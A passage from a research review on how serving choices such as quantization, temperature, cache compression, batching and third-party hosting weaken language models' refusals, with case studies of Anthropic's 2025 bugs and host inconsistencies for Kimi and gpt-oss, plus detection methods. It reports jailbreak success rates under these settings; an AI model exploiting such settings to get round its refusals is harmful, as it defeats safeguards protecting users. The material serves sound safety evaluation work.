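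According to *The Great Pretender* (2026), most jailbreak studies neither fix the temperature nor report it. This makes the studies hard to compare.

### Temperature on a quantized copy

Quantization and temperature act on the same margins, so their effects could compound. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine chat models at full precision, with 8-bit GPTQ and with 4-bit AWQ, each at six temperatures from 0 to 1.0. Six judge models labelled about 322,000 replies.

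At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. It rose most clearly in SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, from 18.5% to 36.0%. Temperature had a larger effect on consistency. In the more vulnerable models, verdicts became much less stable as the temperature rose, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly. Prasad and Pal's measure of flipped decisions reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1.0.

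Prasad and Pal found no "double penalty" from combining quantization with higher temperature. Their index of compound damage, which is positive when the two together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, ranged from -0.195 to +0.045, and most combinations were no worse than that sum. This is encouraging, but they tested only standard 8-bit and 4-bit builds at temperatures up to 1.0, and the OLMo results show that problems can start just above that.

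There is one way in which the two settings can stand in for each other. If quantization shrinks every margin by a factor c, the formula becomes

p(c) = 1 / (1 + exp(c·m/T))

which is the same as running the original model at a temperature of T/c. With c at 0.8, a setting of 0.7 acts like 0.875, and in the earlier example the chance of a compliant opening rises from 5% to 9%. An operator could cancel such a change by lowering the temperature. *TempQuant* (2026) uses this idea to bring a quantized model's probabilities closer to the original's by adjusting temperature and top-p, with the aim of recovering accuracy. Its tests don't cover refusal. A lower temperature also can't undo a shift that pushes some refusals behind their compliant rivals, because it only makes the wrong choice more certain.

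### Turning a model's reasoning off

Many recent models let the operator switch off the written reasoning or limit its length. Jiang and colleagues tried three reasoning settings on DeepSeek's R1 models. One left the reasoning empty, one kept it very short, and one forced the model to reason for longer than it otherwise would.

All three made the models safer than the default did, and the empty setting worked best. That result is surprising, since a model with no room to think might be expected to miss a disguised harmful request. Part of the explanation lies in how reasoning and answers are related. Jiang and colleagues had Llama Guard judge the two parts of each reply separately:

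| Prompts | Both safe | Only the answer unsafe | Only the reasoning unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 41.1% | 1.7% | 22.4% | 34.8% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 49.0% | 6.5% | 8.1% | 36.5% |

Answers to direct requests were unsafe about 4% of the time after safe reasoning and about 61% of the time after unsafe reasoning. A model that doesn't reason can't be led to a harmful answer by unsafe reasoning, and Jiang and colleagues think it relies on a safety "instinct" from earlier training. Longer reasoning also helps, and they suspect this is because it gives the model room to reconsider.

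These results may not carry over to other reasoning models. DeepSeek made the smaller R1 models by further training existing Qwen and Llama models on long chains of thought, which can weaken earlier safety training. A judge compared 350 pairs of replies and rated Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct safer more often than the R1 model made from it. But switching off reasoning could weaken refusals in a model trained to use its reasoning to judge whether a request is harmful.

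For 22.4% of the direct requests, the harmful material appeared only in the reasoning, which users would see only if the serving software failed to hide it.

### Compressing the cache

Some inference settings are meant only to save memory or time, and operators rarely expect them to affect behaviour. The best-studied is compression of the KV cache. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tested eleven models and counted how many of each model's original refusals turned into compliance when its cache was compressed. On AdvBench with a 4-bit cache, Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.8% of its refusals, Mistral-7B 15.2% and Qwen2.5-7B 90.3%.

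An 8-bit cache can also weaken refusal, depending on the number format. Qwen2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with the coarser of two 8-bit formats in vLLM, 7.1% with the finer one, and only 0.2% in a simulation with evenly spaced 8-bit levels. The losses differ because the formats divide their bits differently. The coarser one uses five bits for a number's size and two for its precision, so between 1 and 2 it can store only 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75.

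As with the extreme weight in the earlier rounding example, one channel of the cache with a wide range of values forces coarse rounding levels on the others. In some models, the signals that refusal depends on are in those coarsely rounded channels. In Qwen2.5-7B, the weak point is the first of its 28 layers. Compressing only that layer's cache to 3 bits turned 68.8% of the model's refusals into compliance on the study's smaller test set.

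An operator would probably notice the damage to Qwen. With a 6-bit cache, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose 1,803-fold, and its score for following instructions fell from 69.5% to 16.8%. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) also found that reasoning models from the Qwen2 family collapse with an 8-bit cache unless the first layer is protected, though it measured only accuracy and perplexity. Mistral is more worrying because it lost about one refusal in seven while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

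Larger models did somewhat better. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, stayed safe with a 4-bit cache, but Qwen2.5-72B lost 98.4% of its refusals at 2 bits.

By contrast, Chimeraforge's *Technical Report*, a self-published set of studies, found no change in safety larger than 3 percentage points from 8-bit caches across 12 combinations of test set and model. Both results can be true if the models differ, and Qwen2.5-7B seems unusually fragile. The report has had less outside scrutiny, so it is weak evidence that an 8-bit cache is harmless in an untested model.

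### Speculative decoding and batching

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by letting a small "draft" model propose the next few tokens, which the large model then checks. If the draft model has weaker safety training, its tendencies might affect the answer.

The strict form of the method prevents this. Suppose the large model gives a compliant opening a 12% chance and the draft model gives it 80%. The software accepts a proposed compliant opening with probability 0.12/0.80, or 15%, so it appears 0.80 × 0.15 = 12% of the time, as it would with the large model alone. When the software rejects the proposal, it picks from the tokens that the draft model had underrated, here the refusing one. Some systems use a looser check to gain speed, which no longer guarantees exactly the large model's probabilities.

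Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, compared outputs with and without a draft model, using three pairs of Llama and Qwen models and both the strict and looser checks. With the strict check, 90.66% of the outputs were identical character for character. The safety verdict changed in only 10 of 2,859 comparisons. Kadadekar then trained a draft model to prefer harmful replies, and the outputs were identical to those with the ordinary draft model on all 4,006 samples. The tests used only greedy decoding, so they don't cover the looser check at higher temperatures, where a leak would be more likely. A run with a 70-billion-parameter model had no baseline without a draft model.

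Batching can also change the arithmetic slightly. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many requests the chip handles at once. These differences can change the model's choice only when the options are almost tied.

In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, also by Kadadekar, batching at first appeared to change safety verdicts more often than verdicts on ordinary questions, 0.51% against 0.14% in an automatic comparison. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed cases and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour, which lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16%. In a larger test of 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. Batching made these models slightly more cautious overall, with 159 verdicts changing from compliance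 to refusal and 81 the other way. A separate test varied the other requests in the batch and found no overall effect, although 28 of the 31 changed verdicts were in the unsafe direction.

It seems clear that batching causes the flips. When Kadadekar re-ran 55 of the changed cases, ordinary vLLM reproduced 22 of the flips, while a version whose arithmetic doesn't depend on batch size produced none. Almost all of the evidence on speculative decoding and batching comes from this one independent researcher, and most of it is from small models.

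## What goes wrong when a model is served on new hardware or by another company?

Companies that serve models change cache formats and sampling settings by accident, sometimes several at once, whereas researchers change them deliberately and usually one at a time. The model then typically gives worse answers or makes malformed tool calls. Anthropic accidentally degraded its own Claude models this way in August 2025, on chips it already knew well. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, found that other companies running its openly published Kimi models often got worse results than it did. Neither company published refusal rates, so these cases are good evidence that serving easily goes wrong but only indirect evidence about safety.

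### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic holds its three kinds of chip, Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, to "strict equivalence standards". In August and September 2025, Anthropic had three overlapping faults that made some answers worse:

| Fault | Models | Began | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September |
| A misconfiguration corrupted output on TPUs | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
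| A compiler fault lost the likeliest token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August | 4 to 12 September |

The routing fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change sent more short requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic does not explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests.

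The hourly share understates how many people were affected. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted during this period. Routing was also "sticky", so a user whose first message went to the wrong server would probably have later messages sent there too. Misrouting was rare on other companies' clouds. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

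The second fault came from a speed optimisation that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An English reply might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. This fault was the easiest of the three to recognise, and Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters.

### How the likeliest token disappeared

The third fault had a longer history. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, which is exactly when the sampler should always choose it. The cause was a mismatch between two number formats, and it arose in this way:

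1. Claude's next-token probabilities are in bf16, which is coarse. Between 0.25 and 0.5 it can store only multiples of 1/512, which are about 0.002 apart.
2. By default, the compiler has permission to save time by running some operations in fp32, a much finer 32-bit format.
3. Some steps in choosing a token therefore ran in fp32 and others in bf16, although they had to agree on which token was the most probable.
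4. When they disagreed, the most probable token could drop out of consideration.

In an invented example of how two steps can disagree, token A has a probability of 0.4010 and token B 0.4002. In fp32, A is ahead. In bf16, both round to 205/512, or about 0.4004, so a step using bf16 has to break a tie. If it picks B and the software keeps only one token, A is dropped. This matters little here, because the two tokens were almost equally likely.

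Anthropic put in a workaround for the precision problem. On 26 August 2025 it deployed a rewrite of its sampling code that dealt with the problem, and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a more serious fault in an operation called approximate top-k. Finding the most probable tokens exactly is slow when a model is spread over many chips, so approximate top-k finds them quickly but may make mistakes among the least likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results.

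Engineers struggled to diagnose this fault because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The fault also depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on CPUs. Anthropic eventually switched to exact top-k, which slowed serving much less than it once had, and standardised some other operations on fp32.

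A wide margin between the most likely token and the alternatives protects a refusal from rounding errors and high temperatures, but not from a fault like this, where the sampler can drop the most likely token. Suppose a model gives "I" a 97% chance of opening the reply, on the way to "I can't help with that". If the sampler discards "I", the reply has to start with something from the remaining 3%. Often that would be another refusing word, such as "Sorry", but sometimes it could be a compliant one. Anthropic's postmortem has no refusal figures for the period, so nobody outside the company can tell whether this happened.

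### Why the tests missed it

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks before it deploys a change. Engineers also try the model themselves, and the change goes to a small "canary" group first. None of these steps caught the faults. Anthropic says its evaluations didn't capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

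Random variation in benchmark scores can hide a routing fault. If misrouted requests score 20 points lower than correctly routed ones, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the average score by 0.16 points. On a 500-question benchmark where the model gets 80% right, chance alone moves the score by about 1.8 points from run to run. Even in the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the score would fall by only 3.2 points. A benchmark can detect a routing fault only if its questions go through the same routing as users' requests, which is why Anthropic now plans to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

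Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They limit when engineers can read users' conversations, so engineers often couldn't examine the bad replies. Each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, which looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

User complaints eventually exposed the problem because people notice broken code and stray Thai words. Someone who asks for something harmful and gets it has no reason to complain, so complaints would probably not reveal a drop in refusals.

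Other engineers were sympathetic but had some reservations. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether running on three kinds of chip was worth the effect on Anthropic's customers, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*. Mike Hearn, a commenter on Hacker News, pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one piece of code against a known correct answer. Anthropic's published test for the compiler fault only printed its output. Hearn has a point, since the most probable token is easy to compute on a CPU. But a small isolated test could easily miss a fault that appears only at certain batch sizes and depends on neighbouring operations.

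A second episode occurred in the spring of 2026 despite unit tests. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces a month of complaints to three product changes. Anthropic quickly confirmed that its API and the software that runs the models were unaffected.

- On 4 March it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, to cut long delays. It went back on 7 April after users objected.
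- On 26 March it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made this happen on every later turn instead of once, so Claude kept forgetting why it had made its earlier choices. The bug had passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt asking for at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

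As in 2025, the company's evaluations at first failed to reproduce what users described. Here the developer had correct weights, working hardware and its own serving software, but a single sentence in the prompt still made a measurable difference.

### Kimi on other companies' servers

Anthropic at least controls its whole serving stack, whereas the developer of an open model publishes the weights and dozens of companies then run them however they like. Li, He and colleagues counted 29 such hosts on one Chinese platform in late 2025 in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026). DeepSeek's V3/R1 and its V3.1 were each available from 23 of them. Prices were usually close to the official ones, but speed, context length, error handling and support for standard request formats varied more. Li, He and colleagues make no claim about answer quality.

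Moonshot AI did check quality, starting with tool calls. A tool call is a short structured text that a model writes to make other software do something, such as run a search. The model has to format it exactly right, and the server has to recognise it and pass it on. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* reports that Kimi K2's performance is inconsistent across the companies hosting it and that customers have no easy way to check.

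The 2025 verifier sends each host a fixed set of conversations and compares its replies with those from Moonshot's own service. According to EvalScope's *k2 verifier*, the documentation for a version of the test, the main score measures whether the host's copy calls a tool on the same occasions as the official one. It is an F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the host's tool calls that the official service also made, and R is the share of the official service's calls that the host also made. A second check finds out whether each call fits the schema, the formal description of what the tool accepts.

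Durner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* cites similarity scores for third-party hosts that were up to 38.45 points below the official service for Kimi K2 and up to 19.08 points below for a DeepSeek model. Moonshot, which developed Kimi K2, benefits when rival hosts look bad because it sells access to its own service. But an engineer working on vLLM independently ran into the same problem and published a detailed account of the causes.

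### Where the tool calls went

The engineer ran Moonshot's 4,000 test requests through version 0.11.0 of vLLM. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* gives the results before and after repairs:

| | Moonshot's service | vLLM at first | vLLM after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls attempted | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Invalid | 0 | 30 | 318 |

At first, vLLM produced only 17% as many valid tool calls as Moonshot. The weights were fine, but an engineer found three faults in the software between the weights and the user.

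The largest problem was a missing assistant header at the end of the chat template. Kimi's template adds the header only if the serving software sets a particular option. For security, vLLM passes on only the options that a template function explicitly declares. Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all parameter, so vLLM silently dropped it. The prompt then ended right after the user's message, and the model continued with plain text instead of answering. The engineer found this by applying the template correctly in a separate step and sending the finished prompt straight to the model, which eliminated most of the failures.

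Empty messages caused a second fault. When an earlier turn in a conversation contained a tool call but no text, vLLM converted the empty text into a small data structure. The template was written for plain text, so it inserted the structure's literal notation, including its brackets, into the middle of the prompt, where there should have been nothing.

The last fault was in the program that read the model's output. Kimi is supposed to label each tool call in the form "functions.search:2", but sometimes it wrote just "search:2". The program couldn't find the full stop it expected, so it threw away the whole call. Kimi had picked up the short form from earlier messages in the conversation, which came from other systems with their own labels. Moonshot's service avoids this by renaming all old labels before the model reads them.

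After the repairs, vLLM's F1 score was 83.57%. The post's table lists 1,007 valid calls, but its text gives 971. In many of the remaining failures, the model called a tool that wasn't available in the current request, such as an image generator it had seen earlier in the conversation. vLLM had no equivalent of the Enforcer, the component Moonshot's service uses to stop the sampler from choosing any token that would lead to an unavailable tool.

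So Moonshot's servers were partly responsible for its perfect record of 1,286 valid calls out of 1,286. The same weights produce calls to nonexistent tools when the server doesn't prevent it. A customer comparing hosts would reasonably have blamed a worse copy of the model for a difference that came partly from the servers.

The missing header is the fault most relevant to refusal, because Leong and colleagues found that chat models make much of their safety decision at the end of the template. But nobody sent harmful requests to the broken Kimi setup, so its effect on refusal is unknown.

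### The broader test of 2026

Moonshot AI widened its checks in April 2026, when it released Kimi K2.6. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had reported odd benchmark scores since the release of K2 Thinking, and that misused sampling settings caused a significant portion of them. The company began enforcing a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 on its own service whenever the model reasons. It still saw a stark gap between its service and a third party's on a public benchmark, and after testing various hosts it concluded that such gaps were widespread.

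The new Kimi Vendor Verifier has six parts:

| Test | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| Settings check | Hosts that ignore or fail to enforce temperature, top-p and similar limits |
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | Basic faults in image handling, in about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro (questions about images) | Errors in how the host prepares images |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Cache bugs and quantization damage that appear only in long answers |
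| Tool calls | Calls at the wrong time or in the wrong form |
| SWE-Bench (software repair) | Failures over a whole programming task |

A host has to pass the settings check before moving on to the other checks. Running all of them in sequence took about 15 hours on two servers, each with eight Nvidia H20 chips. Moonshot did not publish its version of the software-repair test because the test depends on a separate secure environment.

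These choices suit the problems Moonshot had seen, but they would test refusal poorly. Mathematics problems reveal errors that build up over thousands of tokens, while whether a model refuses usually depends on the first few. A host could get those first tokens wrong and still score normally on all six tests.

### gpt-oss in the wrong format

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, went wrong in similar ways. Within days the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had given the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, the same mathematics competition through eleven hosts. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, recorded the scores, along with new ones from 20 August after some hosts had made repairs:

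| Host | First result | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |

The competition has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points, and small differences between hosts mean little even with 32 runs per host. The large differences had identifiable causes. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which it had advertised as keeping the original's accuracy. Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so requests for high effort ran at medium. Jiang and colleagues found that reasoning settings also change how safely some models answer, so a host that ignores such a setting may be changing a model's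 safety behaviour as well as its maths score.

The conversation format was a more general difficulty. OpenAI warned that a host that doesn't correctly convert its inputs into the harmony format can expect "cascading generation issues" and, at the very least, worse tool calls. Ordinary users can't fix this, and OpenAI tells those who use gpt-oss through a host that they needn't think about the format because the host will handle it.

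A model's reasoning is particularly easy to lose. The gpt-oss models can call tools partway through their reasoning, and they need the earlier reasoning back before they continue. The most common request format had no standard field for it. Some software used "reasoning" and some used "reasoning_content", so the reasoning could be lost between a host and a customer's program even when each worked correctly. Claude Code's March 2026 bug had much the same effect.

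Even the chat template OpenAI supplied with gpt-oss-120b may have had errors. In a Hugging Face thread, *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, one user listed places where it seemed to differ from OpenAI's published description of the format, mostly in how it handles tool calls. If the user is right, any host that used the template unchanged would have had the same errors.

### A year later

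Hosts had not solved these problems a year after gpt-oss came out. On 4 August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index that compares each host's version of a model with a reference copy, which the firm runs itself according to the developer's instructions. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on a hard tool-calling test, compared with 37% for the reference copy. Some also produced far less reasoning at the same requested setting. For GLM-5.2, another open model, the most restrictive hosts cut replies off before the model had finished reasoning, and they scored half as much as the reference copy or less on a set of very difficult academic questions.

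Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, matched the reference within the margin of error, and DeepSeek's own service scored slightly above it. So many companies can serve a very large model correctly. The lowest-scoring hosts of the other two models generated roughly half as many tokens per task as the reference, which suggests that much of their loss in score came from low token limits and reduced reasoning.

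The reference copies are themselves partly quantized. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* lists DeepSeek V4 Pro's native precision as 4 bits for its expert weights and 8 bits for most of the rest. The firm also ran its DeepSeek and GLM copies with an 8-bit KV cache and its gpt-oss copy with a 16-bit one. A host that runs these models at such low precision is following the developer's recommended setup.

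An older audit suggests that such differences existed long before these models. In the summer of 2024, *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compared 31 versions of Meta's Llama models, hosted by nine companies, with the weights Meta had published. The method collects many replies to the same prompts and tests statistically whether they could have come from the published weights. It flagged versions from several hosts, with the most from Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity. Some versions' replies differed more from those of the published weights than a different language model's would have. The prompts were Wikipedia passages, programming tasks and ordinary chat, with no set of harmful requests.

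### Does refusal differ between hosts?

No published study appears to compare one open model's refusal rates across hosting companies. The verifiers and the Artificial Analysis index cover tool calls, reasoning, images and long documents. A host could do well on all of these even if the model's refusals had weakened, just as several of Kadadekar's quantized builds kept their quality scores despite weaker refusals.

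The closest evidence compares serving programs on the researchers' own machines. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) ran two models in six programs, including vLLM, llama.cpp and Ollama, and sent them jailbreak prompts from a standard set with 12 random seeds. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the prompts consistently. The attack success rate for a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek built from Qwen varied by 8.9 points between the best and worst programs. In the quantization and template tests, too, the same change barely affected one model and noticeably affected another.

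The study describes the weights as identical across programs, which may not be strictly true. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (2026), a similar comparison on models of about a billion parameters, points out that Ollama downloads its own converted 16-bit file. A difference between Ollama and the other programs could therefore come from the conversion as well as from the program. Which one is responsible matters to anyone trying to explain the difference, though hardly to someone choosing a host.

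Durner reports that gpt-oss-20b's scores on security evaluations sometimes differed by 10 points or more between a consumer Nvidia card running Hugging Face's software and a data-centre card running vLLM. Both the hardware and the software changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects, and the figure comes from one person's blog.

Hosts may also save computing power by using fewer of a mixture-of-experts model's sub-networks, or experts, for each token. *SafeStart* (2026) tested this on a model that normally uses eight experts at a time. As judged by Llama Guard 3, attack success was 1.27% with eight or six experts, 2.54% with four, and 31.57% with two. The rise at four experts could be chance. The rise at two depends heavily on the classifier, since a second one found an increase of only 1.48 points, and 67 of the 147 replies newly labelled harmful were degenerate.

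Commercial hosts would be harder to test because they can add their own filters and instructions around the model. Li and colleagues call these "safety wrappers" and list them among the things that vary between hosts. A host could break the model's own refusals and still look safe because its filter blocks the same requests, or its wrapper could make it look stricter than a host that serves the model perfectly. To separate the wrapper's effects from the model's own behaviour, a tester would have to see the exact prompt that reached the model and the raw text that came back, and customers of a hosted service usually can't.

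## Can the lost safety behaviour be detected and repaired?

Someone who still has the original model can detect a sizeable loss of refusals with a few hundred prompts. Two groups report restoring most of what a small model had lost in about an hour or two on one GPU. The repair results are less certain than the detection methods because each group tested its own method, and none tested refusal on a model above 13 billion parameters.

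### Comparing a copy with its original

A copy's refusal rate depends on the prompts and the judge as well as the model, so it means little unless testers compare it with the original model's rate on the same prompts and with the same judge.

Kaya compares the original model and its copy with McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts on which the two get different verdicts. For 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B with a forced start, the copy got the worse verdict on 68 of these prompts and the original on 33. If the two were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would turn up less than once in a thousand tests.

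Using the same prompts for both models also makes the estimate more precise. The standard error of the shift is

√((d - Δ²)/n)

where d is the share of prompts whose label differs, Δ is the shift and n is the number of prompts. In this case it comes to 1.8 percentage points. With different prompts for each model it would be 2.4 points, so the tester would need nearly twice as many prompts for the same precision. If labels differ on 18% of prompts, about 560 prompts give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point shift. Detecting a 2-point shift takes about 3,500.

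A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the copy is as safe as the original, because the test may have been too small to detect one. Kaya counts two models as equivalent only if the 90% interval for the shift lies between -5 and +5 points. For 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B in the forced start, the interval under the automatic judge ran from -3.0 to +3.0, which passes. Under the human labels, which covered fewer replies, it ran from -9.1 to +10.7, which is inconclusive.

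The tester also needs a control, to see what result the method gives when almost nothing has changed. Kaya used an 8-bit build, but even 8-bit rounding may be too large a change for some controls. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* found that two 8-bit builds differed from the original by more than the original differed from itself after a restart.

Other changes, such as a switch of serving program, can look like quantization damage. *Chinese Decision* (2026), a study of models that choose between fixed options, compared 8-bit builds with their 16-bit originals on 307,900 decisions. Accuracy moved by at most 0.018 percentage points, but about 1% of the top choices changed. In a control with 1,200 decisions, switching only the serving program changed as many choices as switching only the precision. A tester who changes both at once can't tell which one caused a difference.

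When comparing builds in a second serving program, Kaya sent the prompts as token IDs so that differences in template handling couldn't affect the result. That is the right way to isolate the effect of rounding, but a test that bypasses the template can't detect a wrong one, so an operator should also send ordinary messages through the finished service.

Measurements inside the model also need a control. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) compared the refusal direction of Qwen2.5-1.5B before and after rounding, and found a cosine similarity of 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.9647 at 4 bits. Two estimates of the direction within the 4-bit model, made from separate halves of the prompts, had a cosine similarity of 0.9803. Rounding to 4 bits had therefore turned the direction by more than measurement noise could explain, even though 0.9647 looks close to 1. This doesn't show that the model refused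 less, and Kadadekar's and Kaya's results suggest that the direction is a poor guide to refusal anyway.

### Checking a server token by token

A refusal test needs harmful prompts and a judge. Another check replays ordinary replies through a trusted copy of the model to test whether that model could have produced them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can work despite small arithmetic differences between machines.

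Their method relies on how many serving programs sample. The program adds a random number to each token's score, scaled by the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can generate them again. The check then goes as follows:

1. The server returns its reply, and the verifier knows the prompt, the seed and the settings.
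2. The verifier feeds the finished text through the trusted copy in one pass, which is often three to five times faster than writing it.
3. At each position, the verifier works out which token the trusted copy would have picked and how far the server's token fell behind it:

δ = (s(v) + T·g(v)) - (s(c) + T·g(c))

Here s is a token's score, g its random number and T the temperature. The trusted copy's choice is v and the server's is c.

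Suppose a refusing token scores 12.0 and a compliant one 11.6, and the temperature is 1. Adding their random numbers, 0.3 and 0.1, gives totals of 12.3 and 11.7, so the trusted copy picks the refusing token. If the server returned the compliant one, δ is the difference between the totals, 0.6. A harmless rounding difference could change the choice only if the totals were almost tied, so δ would then be tiny. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with the range from servers known to be correct.

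When the server was correct, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Checking 300 tokens was enough to tell a server with 4-bit weights from a correct one almost every time. A few thousand tokens revealed an 8-bit KV cache and a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in Llama 3.1 8B. The temperature error was harder to detect in Qwen3-30B-A3B when the range of acceptable results covered two types of Nvidia chip. So a verifier that accepts results from more types of hardware will miss more small faults.

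This kind of check suits the faults that Anthropic's benchmarks missed in 2025. If the sampler drops the most likely token, the trusted copy will usually have picked that token, so δ will be large. Karvonen and colleagues cite that fault as a motivation, and their method detected simulated bugs. A second version compares compressed activations instead of tokens and detects 4-bit weights after two tokens. It checks the calculation but not the sampler, so it would miss a dropped token.

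An outsider can already run the token check on hosts of openly published models by sending requests at temperature zero, where no seed is needed. Cryptographic proofs would give stronger guarantees, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, or about three days for a 100-token reply.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use the same idea against thieves who smuggle out a model's weights by hiding them in its replies. They estimate that the check would slow such a theft at least 200-fold for a 30-billion-parameter model, and point out that it flags both bugs and tampering.

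A token check shows whether a server follows its specification, but not whether the specified model refuses harmful requests. It would flag a 4-bit copy whether the copy refused more or less than the original. It can also miss a template error, because a verifier that replays the text exactly as the server formatted it uses the same wrong template and gets matching results. To catch the error, the verifier has to start from the user's message and apply the correct template itself.

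### Keeping refusals through quantization

The simplest precaution is to keep the weights at 8 bits where memory allows. None of Kaya's 8-bit builds shifted significantly. An 8-bit file is nearly twice the size of a 4-bit one.

The evidence that 8-bit quantization preserves safety behaviour is mixed. *Q-resafe* tested AWQ builds of Llama-2-7B-Chat under sampling settings chosen to provoke harmful replies. At a top-p of 0.7, the attack success rate was 25.1% for the original model, 39.1% at 8 bits and 42.4% at 4 bits. In a simpler test, the rate was 0.3% for the original, 10.5% at 8 bits and 17.4% at 4 bits.

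**Training with quantization.** A developer can also train the model to work with rounded weights, a method called quantization-aware training. At each step, the software computes answers with rounded weights and applies the corrections to a full-precision copy, which it rounds again for the next step. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 Thinking this way at 4 bits. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* (2025) reports that the model has a trillion parameters and that all its published benchmark results come from the 4-bit version. Hosts therefore run the same build that the developer tested, which removes one source of error.

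In its description, NVIDIA calls the resulting speed-up "lossless" but lists no full-precision scores for comparison and no refusal results. Moonshot applied the method during post-training, when models usually learn to refuse, so it may have protected refusals as much as other skills, depending on what the training data contained.

Quantization-aware training doesn't protect refusals if the training data doesn't include them. *Q-resafe* tested two such methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat with harmless chat examples, and the attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 16.9% with one and 42.3% with the other. With ten examples designed to make the model obey, the rate exceeded 80% for both methods. Some of that damage probably comes from the extra training itself, since Lyu and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals at full precision.

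**An alignment term in the quantizer.** Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, change what the quantizer aims for. (PTQ, post-training quantization, means rounding a finished model.) Their quantizer first rescales and rotates each layer's weights so that they lose less in rounding, and builds the reverse step into the activations. Ordinary versions choose the transformation that keeps the output closest to the original's. Wee and colleagues minimise

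KL(tuned, copy) - α·KL(base, copy)

where KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. "Tuned" is the finished chat model, and "base" is the same model before instruction and safety training. The first term keeps the copy close to the tuned model. The second pushes it away from the base model, on the 500 tokens where the tuned and base models differ most. If safety training had cut the probability of a compliant opening from 30% to 5%, a copy that drifted back to 10% would incur a penalty from both terms.

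The researchers tested the method with weights and activations at 4 bits:

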